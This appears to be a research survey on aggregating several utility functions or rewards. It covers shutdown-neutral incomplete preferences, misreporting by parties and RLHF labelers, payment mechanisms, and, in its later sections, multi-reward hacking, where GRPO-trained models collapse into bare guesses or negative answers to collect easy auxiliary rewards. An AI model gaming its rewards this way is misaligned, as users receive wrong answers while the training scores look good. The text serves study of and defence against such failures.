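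But an agent that has to honour its past choices may come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that the preferences still become complete, only earlier, when the agent first picks its plan.

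Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, and which one matters depends on why somebody wants the gaps. Thornley wants to use the gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, because they have no preference between shutting down earlier and later. For that purpose, it matters which plans the agent may pick at the start, and a rule that only stops it from losing money doesn't settle that. Options that the agent never foresaw can force it to settle some comparisons, but Petersen proves that the number of these has a fixed limit, however many choices the agent faces.

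### How strong the pressure is

A broader argument is that advanced AI systems will end up maximising expected utility whatever their designers intend. Developers, competition and eventually AI systems themselves will keep making these systems more capable. Exploitability makes a system less capable, so this process should remove it, and only expected-utility maximisers will be left.

The philosopher Adam Bales thinks each step of this argument is too strong. Some agents that break the axioms aren't open to exploitation. For example, an agent that puts safety strictly first may pay a penny to avoid even a tiny risk of disaster. That may be foolish, but the agent avoids the risk in return, so the trade isn't a certain loss.

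Avoiding exploitation is also less valuable than it seems. To exploit the agent's preferences, a trader has to know them, own the right goods and want to take advantage, and such a trader could often cheat the agent by lying instead. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles, yet their companies survive in competitive markets. Avoiding exploitation by calculating expected utilities over a detailed model of the world also takes an impractical amount of computation. And an agent with cyclic preferences may not want a successor without them, because the successor would pay for some swaps that the agent considers losses.

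Finally, the conclusion predicts very little unless we restrict what the utility function can be about. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back looks exploited, but these trades also maximise a utility function that gives points for having a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. Bales concludes that the pressure probably makes AI systems behave more like expected-utility maximisers than they otherwise would, especially where exploitation is likely. That seems right, but it is much weaker than the claim that an agent must merge its functions to survive.

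### Maximin and the second draw

Maximin is easier to exploit than unanimity, because it does produce strict preferences, and these can change as chance events turn out. If the agent applies maximin to expected scores on the 0-to-1 scales, its best gamble gives A with probability 2/7 and C with probability 5/7. The expected scores are

- first function: 2/7 × 1 + 5/7 × 0.4 = 4/7
- second function: 2/7 × 0 + 5/7 × 0.8 = 4/7

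The draw has an expected score of about 0.571 on both functions, more than the 0.5 that B guarantees. If it gives C, the agent's lower score is 0.4. Maximin values another draw at 0.471 even after a fee that lowers each score by 0.1, so the agent would pay that fee to draw again. It would also pay after drawing A, since its lower score would then be 0.

An agent that considers only the next draw pays every time. After nine fees it is worse off on both functions than it was after the first draw, whatever it drew then and whatever it holds now. Looking ahead limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the agent knows it will get exactly three offers. It knows it will accept the last one whatever it is holding, so it declines the first two to avoid wasting fees and pays for the third. That leaves it with an expected 0.471 on each function, when it could have had 0.571 without paying. This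 example comes much closer to Gustafsson's standard than the swaps between B and C did.

A committee with vetoes would refuse the second draw, because the second function's score would fall from 0.8 to an expected 0.471. An agent that takes the lower of the two functions' scores for each outcome, and then averages those lower scores, would also refuse it.

Defenders of maximin can reply that the agent should stick to its plan. It chose the gamble because the gamble was fair to both functions, and it knew then that it might draw C. Decision theorists call this resolute choice. As Petersen describes it, the agent picks the best plan assuming it will carry it out, and then does so even if it would later prefer something else. A resolute agent accepts the first draw, pays no fees and keeps its expected 0.571.

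This requires more of the agent than Thornley's policy does. Thornley's agent only has to choose one way when it has no preference, whereas the maximin agent has to act against a strict preference. It also has to remember how it came to hold C. An agent that received C as a gift should pay up to 0.171 for a draw, but an agent that drew C should refuse, even though both hold the same plan and face the same offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1988 proof by Peter Hammond that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or care about something besides consequences. The resolute agent does the latter, because it gives weight to a draw that is already over. If it loses its memory, or if someone can persuade it to plan afresh, it will start paying fees again. A safer method is to let a machine make the draw and carry out the result before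 the agent can reconsider.

After the draw, a resolute maximin agent responds to the offer of another draw as a weighted-sum maximiser with weights of 4/7 and 3/7 would. A and C tie under those weights, so a second draw is never worth a fee. Maximin only adds a reason to pick this particular gamble at the start.

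## Whether a function gains by being misreported

Misreporting matters only when the utility functions come from people or systems that can choose what to report. For example, two business partners could misreport their preferences to an agent that asks what they want, and people who care how a language model turns out could misreport the judgements a company trains it on. There is little risk when an agent weighs two moral theories or averages reward models that its own developers trained.

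In the four-plan example, min-max rescaling with equal weights picks C if both parties are honest, but the first party can change the choice to B by reporting C as worth 0. The first party's true score then rises from 40 to 60, and the second party's falls from 8 to 5.

Understating C can't backfire on the first party, whatever the second party reports, so the first party doesn't need to know the second function. It gives A a full point and D nothing, so A always totals at least 1 and D at most 1. The worst that can happen is a tie that includes D, and a coin flip between A and D is worth 50 to the first party, which is still more than C.

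The second party can respond by lying too, reporting that B is worth 0 and C is worth the full 10. A, C and D then tie at 1.0. If the agent breaks the tie at random, the parties' expected scores are about 0.47 and 0.6 on the rescaled functions. Both would do better with a coin flip between B and C, which gives 0.5 and 0.65.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A rule is strategyproof if no party can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship if it doesn't use chance, at least three options can win, and the parties may have any preferences. A dictatorship always picks the favourite of one fixed party. Most statements of the theorem concern rules that take rankings, but Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*,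 note that it also holds when the parties report full utility functions.

In *intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong states without proof that no Pareto-efficient normalisation is immune to lying unless it is dictatorial. This follows from the theorem when there are at least three options. Each option can win, because a Pareto-efficient rule picks any option that every party strictly prefers to the rest, and an agent that maximises a rescaled sum picks a single option, apart from ties. The theorem doesn't cover choices between two options, where a majority vote is strategyproof. It also shows only that a profitable lie exists in some situation, and such situations may be rare.

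Letting the rule use chance helps a little. Gibbard proved in 1977 that if a rule takes rankings and always picks an option when every party ranks it first, the rule is strategyproof only if it is a random dictatorship. Such a rule draws one party, with probabilities fixed in advance, and picks that party's favourite. Hylland extended the result in 1980 to rules that take full utility functions. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) give a simpler proof for functions scaled from 0 to 1 in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, and Dutta and colleagues repaired one step of it in 2008.

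Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) prove in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* that a strategyproof rule that meets a continuity condition can use only the parties' rankings. The sizes of the utility gaps between options then have no effect, so normalising the utilities changes nothing. Without the continuity condition, a strategyproof rule can use the gaps. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen describe a strategyproof lottery that does, and with three options and many parties it has a better worst case than any strategyproof rule based on rankings alone.

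### Drawing one function at random

A random dictatorship is strategyproof because a party's report matters only if the agent draws that party, and the agent then does whatever is best according to the report. A false report therefore cannot lead to anything the party likes more. The rule also needs no common unit, because the agent never adds one function to another.

The drawback is that the agent never compromises. In the four-plan example, an even draw picks A or D half the time each, for expected scores of (0.5, 0.5). Plan B gives (0.6, 0.5), which is better for the first party and no worse for the second. So the draw isn't Pareto efficient once gambles count as options, and Armstrong's statement still holds.

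With more parties the loss can be very large. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but share a second choice, which a random dictatorship never picks. Suppose each voter values their own favourite at 1, the shared option at 0.99 and everyone else's favourites at 0. A random dictatorship then gives each voter an expected score of 0.001.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen measure the loss as a share of the highest possible total of 0-to-1 scores. No strategyproof rule can guarantee 94% of that total. With three options and many parties, letting a randomly drawn party choose guarantees about half, and a more elaborate lottery guarantees just over 66%. These are worst-case figures, so the usual loss may be much smaller.

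The random dictator method of normalising doesn't share this protection, because the agent still maximises a sum.

An agent can avoid some of the randomness if it knows what kinds of utility functions the parties have. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) studies a rule that picks an option for certain if all but k voters rank it first, and otherwise picks the first choice of a randomly drawn voter. Suppose k is 1 and there are ten voters. Eight rank Y first, Alice ranks X first and Y second, and the last voter ranks first an option Z that Alice hates. If Alice falsely ranks Y first, Y has nine votes and is certain to win. She gives up a one-in-ten chance of X and escapes a one-in-ten chance of Z. The lie benefits her only if the difference in her utility between Y and Z is larger than the difference between X and Y.

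In general, nobody gains by lying under this rule if every voter's functions satisfy

best − second best ≥ k × (second best − worst)

The condition is hard to meet, and it fails in exactly the cases where a compromise would be most useful. Lederer proves that if voters may be nearly indifferent between their top two options, no strategyproof rule that avoids Pareto-dominated options can be much more decisive than an even random draw.

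### Whether variance discourages lying

Armstrong reports that Cotton-Barratt showed that variance normalisation resists lying, "in a certain sense", when a party doesn't know the other functions. Armstrong says he didn't fully understand the point, and he gives no proof. The main published argument for variance normalisation, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, is that it gives each function an equal say.

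The theorem shows that full immunity to misreporting is impossible. In the four-plan example, variance normalisation picks C when the reports are honest and B when the first party reports C as worth 0, so the lie works as well as it did under min-max.

A limited version of the claim does follow from the voting argument for variance, which gives a report a very small weight and treats the other functions as unknown. If a party's true function is U but it reports V, its chance of changing the choice from b to a depends on the reported gap, V(a) − V(b), while its gain is the true gap, U(a) − U(b). Averaged over all pairs, the party's expected gain is proportional to

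covariance of V and U = correlation × standard deviation of V × standard deviation of U

Variance normalisation fixes the standard deviation of V, so the party can change only the correlation between V and U. This correlation is highest when V has the same shape as U, so the party does best by reporting honestly. Min-max fixes only the range of V, so the party can increase its expected gain by reporting 1 for everything above its average and 0 for everything below. For the first function in the four-plan example, this raises the covariance from 0.13 to 0.15.

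Exaggeration also becomes risky under variance normalisation. Suppose the second function scores the four plans 0, 3, 3 and 10. If the first party is honest, the agent picks A, the first party's favourite. If the first party reports C as worth 0, a lie that was safe under min-max, the standard deviation of its reported function rises, so the agent shrinks all its scores by 15%. The agent then picks D, the first party's least favourite.

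This protection is weak for two partners with equal weights who know each other's tastes. It is more useful when thousands of strangers report to the same agent, provided they can't guess which options are close to winning.

### Threats and the worst outcome

Armstrong worries that min-max invites extortion because it counts the worst outcome. He gives no worked example, but the four plans provide one. Suppose an outsider threatens to cause a disaster if the agent sends a certain blank email. The disaster scores −200 on the first function and 0 on the second. The agent has no reason to send the email, but sending it is now the worst available option on the first function.

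The first function's range grows from 100 to 300, so rescaling shrinks the gaps between the four plans on that function to a third of their former size. C now totals 1.60 and D totals 1.67. The agent switches from C to D, and the first party's score falls from 40 to 0, even though the outsider never has to carry out the threat. Anyone who favours the second function has a motive to arrange such a threat.

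Under min-max, parties also have a reason to hide what they fear. The first party could undo the damage by reporting that the disaster is no worse than D. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly complains that min-max gives overwhelming weight to theories under which no outcome counts as bad.

The agent can discount threats it doesn't believe. Armstrong replies that min-max uses the expected utility of each policy, not its worst possible outcome. If the agent gives the threat a 1% chance of being real, the disaster must score about −20,000 to have the same effect.

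Mean-max, which Armstrong prefers, is less vulnerable but not immune, because a disaster also lowers the average. In this example, min-max switches to D when the disaster is worse than −100, and mean-max when it is worse than −240. The random dictator method isn't affected, since no utility function ranks the disaster highest. An agent that set its scales before it heard the threat would be safe under any of the methods.

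### Labelers who want to steer the model

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human labelers compare pairs of responses, and the developers use the comparisons to estimate a reward, then train the model to increase it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when labelers answer strategically.

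In one of their examples, the first labeler cares only about one feature of a response, such as detail, and the second cares only about another, such as clarity. Response a scores ½ on both. Response b scores ¾ on detail and 0 on clarity. If both labelers answer honestly, a method that maximises the sum of their rewards picks a, and each gets ½. If the first labeler pretends to dislike clarity as much as the second likes it, their preferences about clarity cancel out and the method picks b. The first labeler's reward rises to ¾ and the second's falls to 0. A similar lie works against a method that uses maximin.

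A single liar can also ruin the result for everyone else. Suppose one labeler slightly prefers a response that is almost worthless to the group but rich in a feature that nobody values. By claiming to care intensely about that feature, the labeler can make the method choose that response, and the total falls from near its maximum to almost nothing. The liar in this example claims a preference k − 1 times as strong as that of any other labeler, where k is the number of labelers, so limiting everyone to the same strength of preference would prevent this particular attack.

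Kleine Buening and colleagues then use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries to show that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total. With ten labelers, that is a tenth. The bad case resembles the one with 1,000 voters, in that everyone has a different favourite but the same second choice, which they like almost as much.

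Their own method avoids this limit by assuming that training can adjust every feature independently. It estimates how much each labeler values each feature, then takes the median for each feature. If the median is positive, the model produces as much of the feature as possible, and if it is negative, as little as possible. A labeler who already wants more of a feature gains nothing by exaggerating, because the median doesn't depend on how far above it a report lies. Pretending to want less can only move the median the wrong way. With perfect estimates, honesty is therefore always optimal.

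In practice the estimates contain errors, so the method cautiously uses the worst medians consistent with the data. Errors can change a median's sign, so a labeler may still gain by lying. The possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeler, so four times as many comparisons halve it. This holds only if each labeler's comparisons cover the whole range of things the model might do.

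The assumption about features doesn't hold in many real conflicts. A response can't be both as short and as thorough as possible, and no setting of the four plans gives both parties their favourite. The method's other guarantee is that its results approach the best possible total as labelers and comparisons increase. This also requires the median preference to match the average. If 60% of labelers mildly dislike a feature (−1) and 40% strongly like it (+3), the average is +0.6, so the best policy provides the feature. But the method removes it because the median is −1, and adding more labelers won't correct this.

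Another approach, which Kleine Buening and colleagues attribute to Hao and Duan (2024), is to take a weighted average of labelers' answers and adjust the weights over time to favour the most accurate labeler. This gives labelers a reason to answer honestly, but it assumes that some answers are more accurate than others and that labelers want to influence the estimated reward rather than the finished model.

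### Charging for influence

Payments can discourage lying while preserving the best compromise. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model. Training maximises the sum of the groups' rewards, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

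Without payments, lying nearly always pays. If a group gives every response some positive value and isn't indifferent between them, it can gain by understating the value of its least favourite, whatever the others report. Sun and colleagues therefore adapt a standard payment from auction theory, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which charges each group for the loss it causes the others:

payment = others' total if the group were absent − others' total under the actual choice

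In the four-plan example, the agent would pick D without the first party, and the second party would get 1. The table shows what the first party gets from each plan it could bring about, assuming its 0-to-1 scores are also its values in money.

| Plan | Value to first party | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

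With the payment, lying to get B leaves the first party with 0.1 instead of 0.2, because the party now bears the second party's losses. Its net gain is therefore highest when the true total is highest.

This works only if the agent knows what the scores are worth in money. Suppose the first party would pay three times as much as the agent assumes. Its net gain is 3 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.0 if it reports honestly and 3 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.3 if it lies to get B. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a group's value in money equals its normalised reward multiplied by its size. Letting groups state their own values in money would make this assumption unnecessary, but it would give more influence to groups that can afford to pay.

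If errors distort each reward by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying about its reward model. The payments work for weighted sums but not for maximin or the Nash product, because those two rules don't split into separate contributions that the formula can add and subtract.

Sun and colleagues tested the scheme with Llama-2 7B, a small open model, and two groups at a time. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humour. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group. Once the payments were subtracted, honest reporting was best in every case. To save computation, the researchers chose among blends of models that were each trained on one reward. They tested only these two kinds of lie.

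In theory, the payments don't reduce the model's quality, but calculating them takes a lot of compute. The company needs one extra training run per group to find out what it would have trained without that group. It could instead reuse intermediate versions of the final model, but a group's report affects those versions, so honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to be the group's best strategy. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, though the company may then have to pay a group instead of charging it.

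## Whether adding rewards leads a trained model to collect the easy ones

Training on a sum of rewards can go wrong because it may raise the total mainly through the rewards that are easiest to earn, even if each reward measures something useful and nobody misreports anything. Weighted sums are still the usual choice, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls them the "dominant practical workaround" for training on several rewards at once.

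In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (October 2026), the most detailed study of this problem, Li and colleagues trained language models on a primary reward, usually correctness, and an easier auxiliary reward, such as brevity. When they averaged the two rewards, the model often ended up earning the auxiliary reward almost every time and the primary reward much less often than a model trained on correctness alone.

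### A sure guess against a likely solution

Li and colleagues start with a simple model of a single prompt, in which each of the two rewards is either 0 or 1. The language model can choose among three behaviours: two that we can call guessing and solving, and a useless one that earns neither reward.

- Guessing always earns the auxiliary reward, and with probability η it earns the primary reward too.
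- Solving earns both rewards with probability η. The rest of the time, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ and otherwise earns nothing.

η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ measures how reliably the language model succeeds when it tries to solve the problem. The table uses η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, and assumes that the developers really value the primary reward nine times as much as the auxiliary one.

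| Outcome | Chance if guessing | Chance if solving | Equal average | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary only | 0 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Auxiliary only | 0.90 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The equal average gives guessing an expected score of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Solving gets 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505, because it sometimes fails. The true reward is 0.19 for guessing and 0.83 for solving, so the average picks the much worse behaviour. In general, guessing leads by

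(1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × (credit for earning one reward)

which here is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045. The lead is small, but it is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1.

This result depends on which behaviours are available, and the simple model leaves out any that are good at earning both rewards. If the language model could also do something that earned both rewards 60% of the time and neither otherwise, that behaviour would have an average reward of 0.6, higher than guessing.

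### What the theorem proves

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO trains a model to guess under a class of aggregation rules. The rule must be symmetric, so swapping the two rewards' values doesn't change the score. It must also give a higher score for one reward than for none, and at least as high a score for two as for one. If η and ρ are below 1, GRPO's average update then drives the probability of guessing towards 1, whatever the language model did at the start. The theorem covers the equal-weight sum and any curved rule that gives a positive score for a single success. It doesn't cover the minimum or a Nash product with a baseline of zero, because these give a score of zero unless the response earns both rewards.

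The proof compares a guess with an attempted solution, using the same random draw for both. With probability η, both earn both rewards. Otherwise the guess always earns one reward, and the solution earns one with probability ρ. The guess therefore never scores lower and sometimes scores higher. Raising a response's reward never lowers its advantage under GRPO, so guessing always has a higher expected advantage than solving. The useless behaviour has the lowest expected advantage and disappears. The advantages in each group add up to zero, so once only guessing and solving remain, guessing has a positive expected advantage and solving has a negative one.

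Solving can still be more common than guessing for a long time, because training strengthens a behaviour more when the model tries it often. In one calculation, the model starts out solving 45% of the time and guessing 5%. Solving becomes more common at first, but guessing eventually overtakes it and reaches 99% after 10,235 updates. Another starting point, with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, takes about a million updates. The theorem describes where training eventually ends, so a developer can't use it to predict what will happen in a run of 500 steps.

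The theorem also assumes a single prompt, two yes-or-no rewards and exact average updates instead of random samples. It doesn't cover methods that standardise each reward separately, such as GDPO. In calculations with ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, a model trained with such a method could keep solving when η was above 0.18, provided it already solved often enough.

### When the short guess is the better answer

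The takeover counts as reward hacking only if the true reward favours solving. If the true reward gives weight w_P to the primary reward and w_A to the auxiliary one, solving is better exactly when

ρ × w_P > w_A

If the developers value both rewards equally, the equal average is the true reward and the model is right to guess.

Guessing can be right even for someone who cares much more about correctness than brevity. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.75 and brevity 0.25, but the model solves the problem in only 30% of its attempts. With η still at 0.1, guessing is worth 0.325 and trying to solve the problem about 0.303. A long wrong answer wastes the reader's time, so a short wrong one may be better when the model can rarely solve the problem. If only correctness matters, trying to solve it is better whenever the model has any chance of success.

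### Why a small weight can fail on hard prompts

Given the inequality, an easy fix might be to give the auxiliary reward a smaller weight during training. Solving then has the higher expected reward as long as the auxiliary weight divided by the primary weight is below ρ. With a primary weight of 0.9 and an auxiliary weight of 0.1, this ratio is 0.11, so solving should have the higher expected reward unless fewer than about one in nine serious attempts succeed. Training that followed the expected reward exactly would then favor solving.

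GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, so it doesn't follow the expected reward exactly. Suppose the model writes eight responses to a hard problem, and all are wrong, but two are short. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the short responses get a reward of 0.1 and the long ones get 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. If the developer cuts the brevity weight to 0.001, the advantages stay the same, because the division cancels the change.

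If one of the six long responses is correct, its advantage is +2.62 and the short responses get −0.13. A small weight therefore works only in groups that contain a correct response, and most groups on hard problems contain none.

Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight has to be for solving the task to earn more than the auxiliary reward when no response can earn both. The table shows the largest such weight as a fraction of the primary weight.

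| Success rate ρ | Following expected reward | GRPO, model mostly solves at first | GRPO, model mostly guesses at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

GRPO tolerates a larger secondary weight than expected reward does on easy prompts, but a smaller one on hard prompts. The zero means that guessing beat solving at every weight they tried, down to a thousandth of the primary weight. Most training sets include some hard prompts, so no single weight is safe for every prompt. But these calculations treat each prompt separately. What a real model learns on one prompt affects how it responds to others, so easy prompts might teach it to keep solving, or hard ones might teach it to guess everywhere.

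### Bare guesses and negative numbers

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, with responses limited to 512 tokens. In one setting, any response shorter than 200 tokens earned the auxiliary reward. In the other, any response whose final answer was a negative number earned it, which imitates a flaw in an automatic grader. Only about 5% of the correct answers were negative.

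The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on problems it hadn't trained on. "Solved" is the share of problems that the model got right at least once in four attempts, and "correct and short" is the share of single attempts that earned both rewards.

| Training reward | Solved, brevity setting | Average length in tokens | Correct and short | Solved, negative-answer setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 | 0.076 |
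| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 | 0.634 |
| Equal average | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 | 0.051 |
| Each reward standardised separately | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 | 0.021 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, every method except Li and colleagues' own, Trust-Anchored Gating, produced a model that wrote a bare answer of about nine tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the smaller model trained on the average of the rewards replied "1" with no working, but the correct answer is 4. Such guesses were correct about a fifth of the time.

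Weighting correctness at 0.9 and the auxiliary reward at 0.1 worked for Qwen3-4B in the negative-answer setting. The model solved 61.6% of the problems, close to the 63.4% it solved with the correctness reward alone. The same weights failed for Qwen3-1.7B, which gave negative answers almost every time and solved only 4.0%. Lowering the auxiliary weight from 0.5 to 0.1 delayed the smaller model's collapse but didn't prevent it.

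The failures in the table have different causes. The model trained on the equal average earned more of that average than the alternatives, about 0.60 per attempt compared with 0.57 under gating and 0.35 for correctness alone. That fits the usual definition of reward hacking if correctness matters most. But the model trained with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 earned only 0.28 on its own weighted sum, while the model trained on correctness alone would have earned 0.47. Training on the minimum failed in the same way, since gating produced more responses that were both correct and short. In these two cases the better policy had the higher reward, but GRPO failed to find it.

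Once the model has settled on guessing, it is hard to train it back to writing full solutions. One run used a constraint that required at least half the responses to be short. The penalty weight fell to zero within about twenty steps of the model meeting the constraint, so only correctness counted from then on. The model still ended up writing nine-token guesses, presumably because it no longer wrote enough full solutions for training to reward.

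The 512-token limit probably made the collapse more likely. The untrained Qwen3-4B used 497 tokens on average, so the limit must have cut off many answers, and only about 5% of its attempts were correct. Even if all the problems were equally hard, about two-thirds of its groups of eight responses would contain no correct one at first. Lowering the auxiliary weight has no effect in those groups.

The collapse also occurred in programming, where the auxiliary reward went to programs that ran quickly. Qwen3-4B solved 35.0% of the problems when trained on the average, 59.3% with correctness alone and 59.5% with gating. It had solved 45.9% before training, so training on the average made it worse at programming.

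### Paying for extras only when the answer is right

Trust-Anchored Gating picks one reward as the anchor and pays for the others only if the response earns the anchor. With auxiliary rewards R_k and positive weights λ_k, the training reward is

anchor × (1 + Σ λ_k R_k) ÷ (1 + Σ λ_k)

The rule is a veto on wrong answers. With one auxiliary reward and λ = 1, a wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, a correct long answer gets 0.5, and a correct short one gets 1. In the example with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, guessing now scores 0.1 and solving scores 0.505.

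Li and colleagues prove that if the primary reward is the anchor, GRPO's average update leads to solving from any starting point whenever λ > 0, η < 1 and ρ > 0. A wrong short answer always has the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage can't be positive. Anchoring removes the problem with hard prompts, because a group with no correct response now produces no update. The theorem relies on the same simplifications as the first one, and the result it predicts can still take a very long time to appear if successes are rare.

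Gating made Qwen3-4B's answers 44% shorter than they were with training on correctness alone, but lowered the share of problems solved from 0.634 to 0.581. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much brevity is worth. If correctness is worth nine times as much as brevity, the two models are nearly tied, at 0.46 per attempt for gating and 0.47 for correctness alone. The choice of λ mattered little. On the smaller model, values from 0.25 to 4 gave between 25% and 28% correct attempts, compared with 31% for correctness alone.

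Gating's advantage over simpler rules was also smaller in some settings. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a brevity limit of 128 tokens, 63% of attempts were correct with gating, compared with between 55% and 62% with the equal average and the minimum. The simpler rules came this close because the model learned to fit some reasoning within the limit. Rewarding correctness alone gave 77%.

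### Choosing the anchor

A developer who knows which reward matters most can make it the anchor. Li and colleagues also propose an automatic test. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the original, and choose the reward that moved its copy least. They expect a reward with an easy shortcut to pull the model towards strange behaviour that it rarely showed before.

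To measure the movement, they let the trained copy write responses and calculate the average, over all tokens, of

log(probability under the copy ÷ probability under the original)

This measure is high when the copy often writes things that the original would almost never write. The test has to use the copy's responses because the original's would rarely contain the new behaviour. On Qwen3-4B, the measure was 0.52 for correctness and 1.46 for negative answers. The gap was much larger on Qwen3-1.7B, with 0.18 for correctness and 4.25 for negative answers. The test selected correctness in every setting.

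The test relies on at least one reward having no unusual shortcut, and on the important reward being the one that changes the model least. The second assumption isn't generally true. If a model is already polite, a reward for politeness will hardly change it, and the test could make politeness the anchor. A reward that gives every response the same score wouldn't change the model at all. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward, and that their method suits tasks with a single primary objective. Where several objectives matter equally, gating on one of them would be arbitrary.

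### Giving more weight to whatever lags behind

Instead of gating, a developer can raise the weight of a reward that the model is neglecting. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this on models trained with three rewards for mathematics: accuracy, format and length. Each reward runs from 0 to 1. With equal weights, the model started writing short, neatly formatted wrong answers, so the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

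Under equal weights, a wrong answer that meets the format and length criteria scores 2, while a correct answer that fails both scores 1. A correct answer that meets all three criteria scores 3, so the sum still ranks the ideal answer first. The rewards hardly conflict, because the length reward gives full marks to anything up to 2,800 tokens. Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns format and length sooner than correctness, and then produces too few correct answers for GRPO to learn from.

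*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports this explanation. It finds that when one requirement is much easier than another, rewarding partial success can leave a model stuck on the easy one, and rewarding only full success can teach both faster. Taking the minimum of the rewards gives credit only for full success, but it did badly in Li and colleagues' experiments. In those experiments, a bare guess met both requirements about a fifth of the time, much more often than the untrained model's full answers did.

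Yuan and colleagues' method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, recalculates the weights during training. With K rewards, the weight of reward i is

K × (S_i × V_i × P_i) ÷ Σ (S_j × V_j × P_j)

- S_i is larger when the reward's recent average is below the average of all the rewards.
- V_i is larger when the reward varies a lot relative to its average.
- P_i is larger when the reward has stopped improving or is falling.

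The shortfall term is S_i = log(1 + exp(5 × shortfall)) at the paper's standard setting. Suppose accuracy averages 0.09, and format and length both average 0.94. The shortfall term alone would give accuracy a weight of about 2.6 and the other two about 0.2 each. With those weights, a correct but untidy answer would score 2.6 and a neat but wrong one 0.4.

The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three mathematics benchmarks, out of 100.

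| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Proximal Policy Optimization, equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 |

The model trained with adaptive weights scored 23 points higher on accuracy than the equal-weight model, but 24 points lower on format and 25 lower on length. The equal-weight model is therefore better if the three rewards matter equally. The adaptive model is better if a point of accuracy is worth more than about 2.1 points of format or length, which most people who want correct answers would accept. Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to hard problems, where longer reasoning reached the 3,000-token limit before the model could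 close the required tags. These responses failed on both format and length.

The comparison with fixed weights is less convincing than it looks, because the only uneven weights tested were 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. With those weights, a correct answer that fails on format and length only ties with a wrong answer that passes on both. A fixed weight of 2.6 on accuracy would have been a fairer test.

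The last two rows also suggest that GRPO is part of the problem. With the same equal weights, GDPO and Proximal Policy Optimization kept most of the untrained model's accuracy. Adaptive weights still raised their accuracy, to 57.2 and 57.8. However, these are mostly single runs, and other settings of the adaptive method gave accuracies as low as 54.5 under GRPO.

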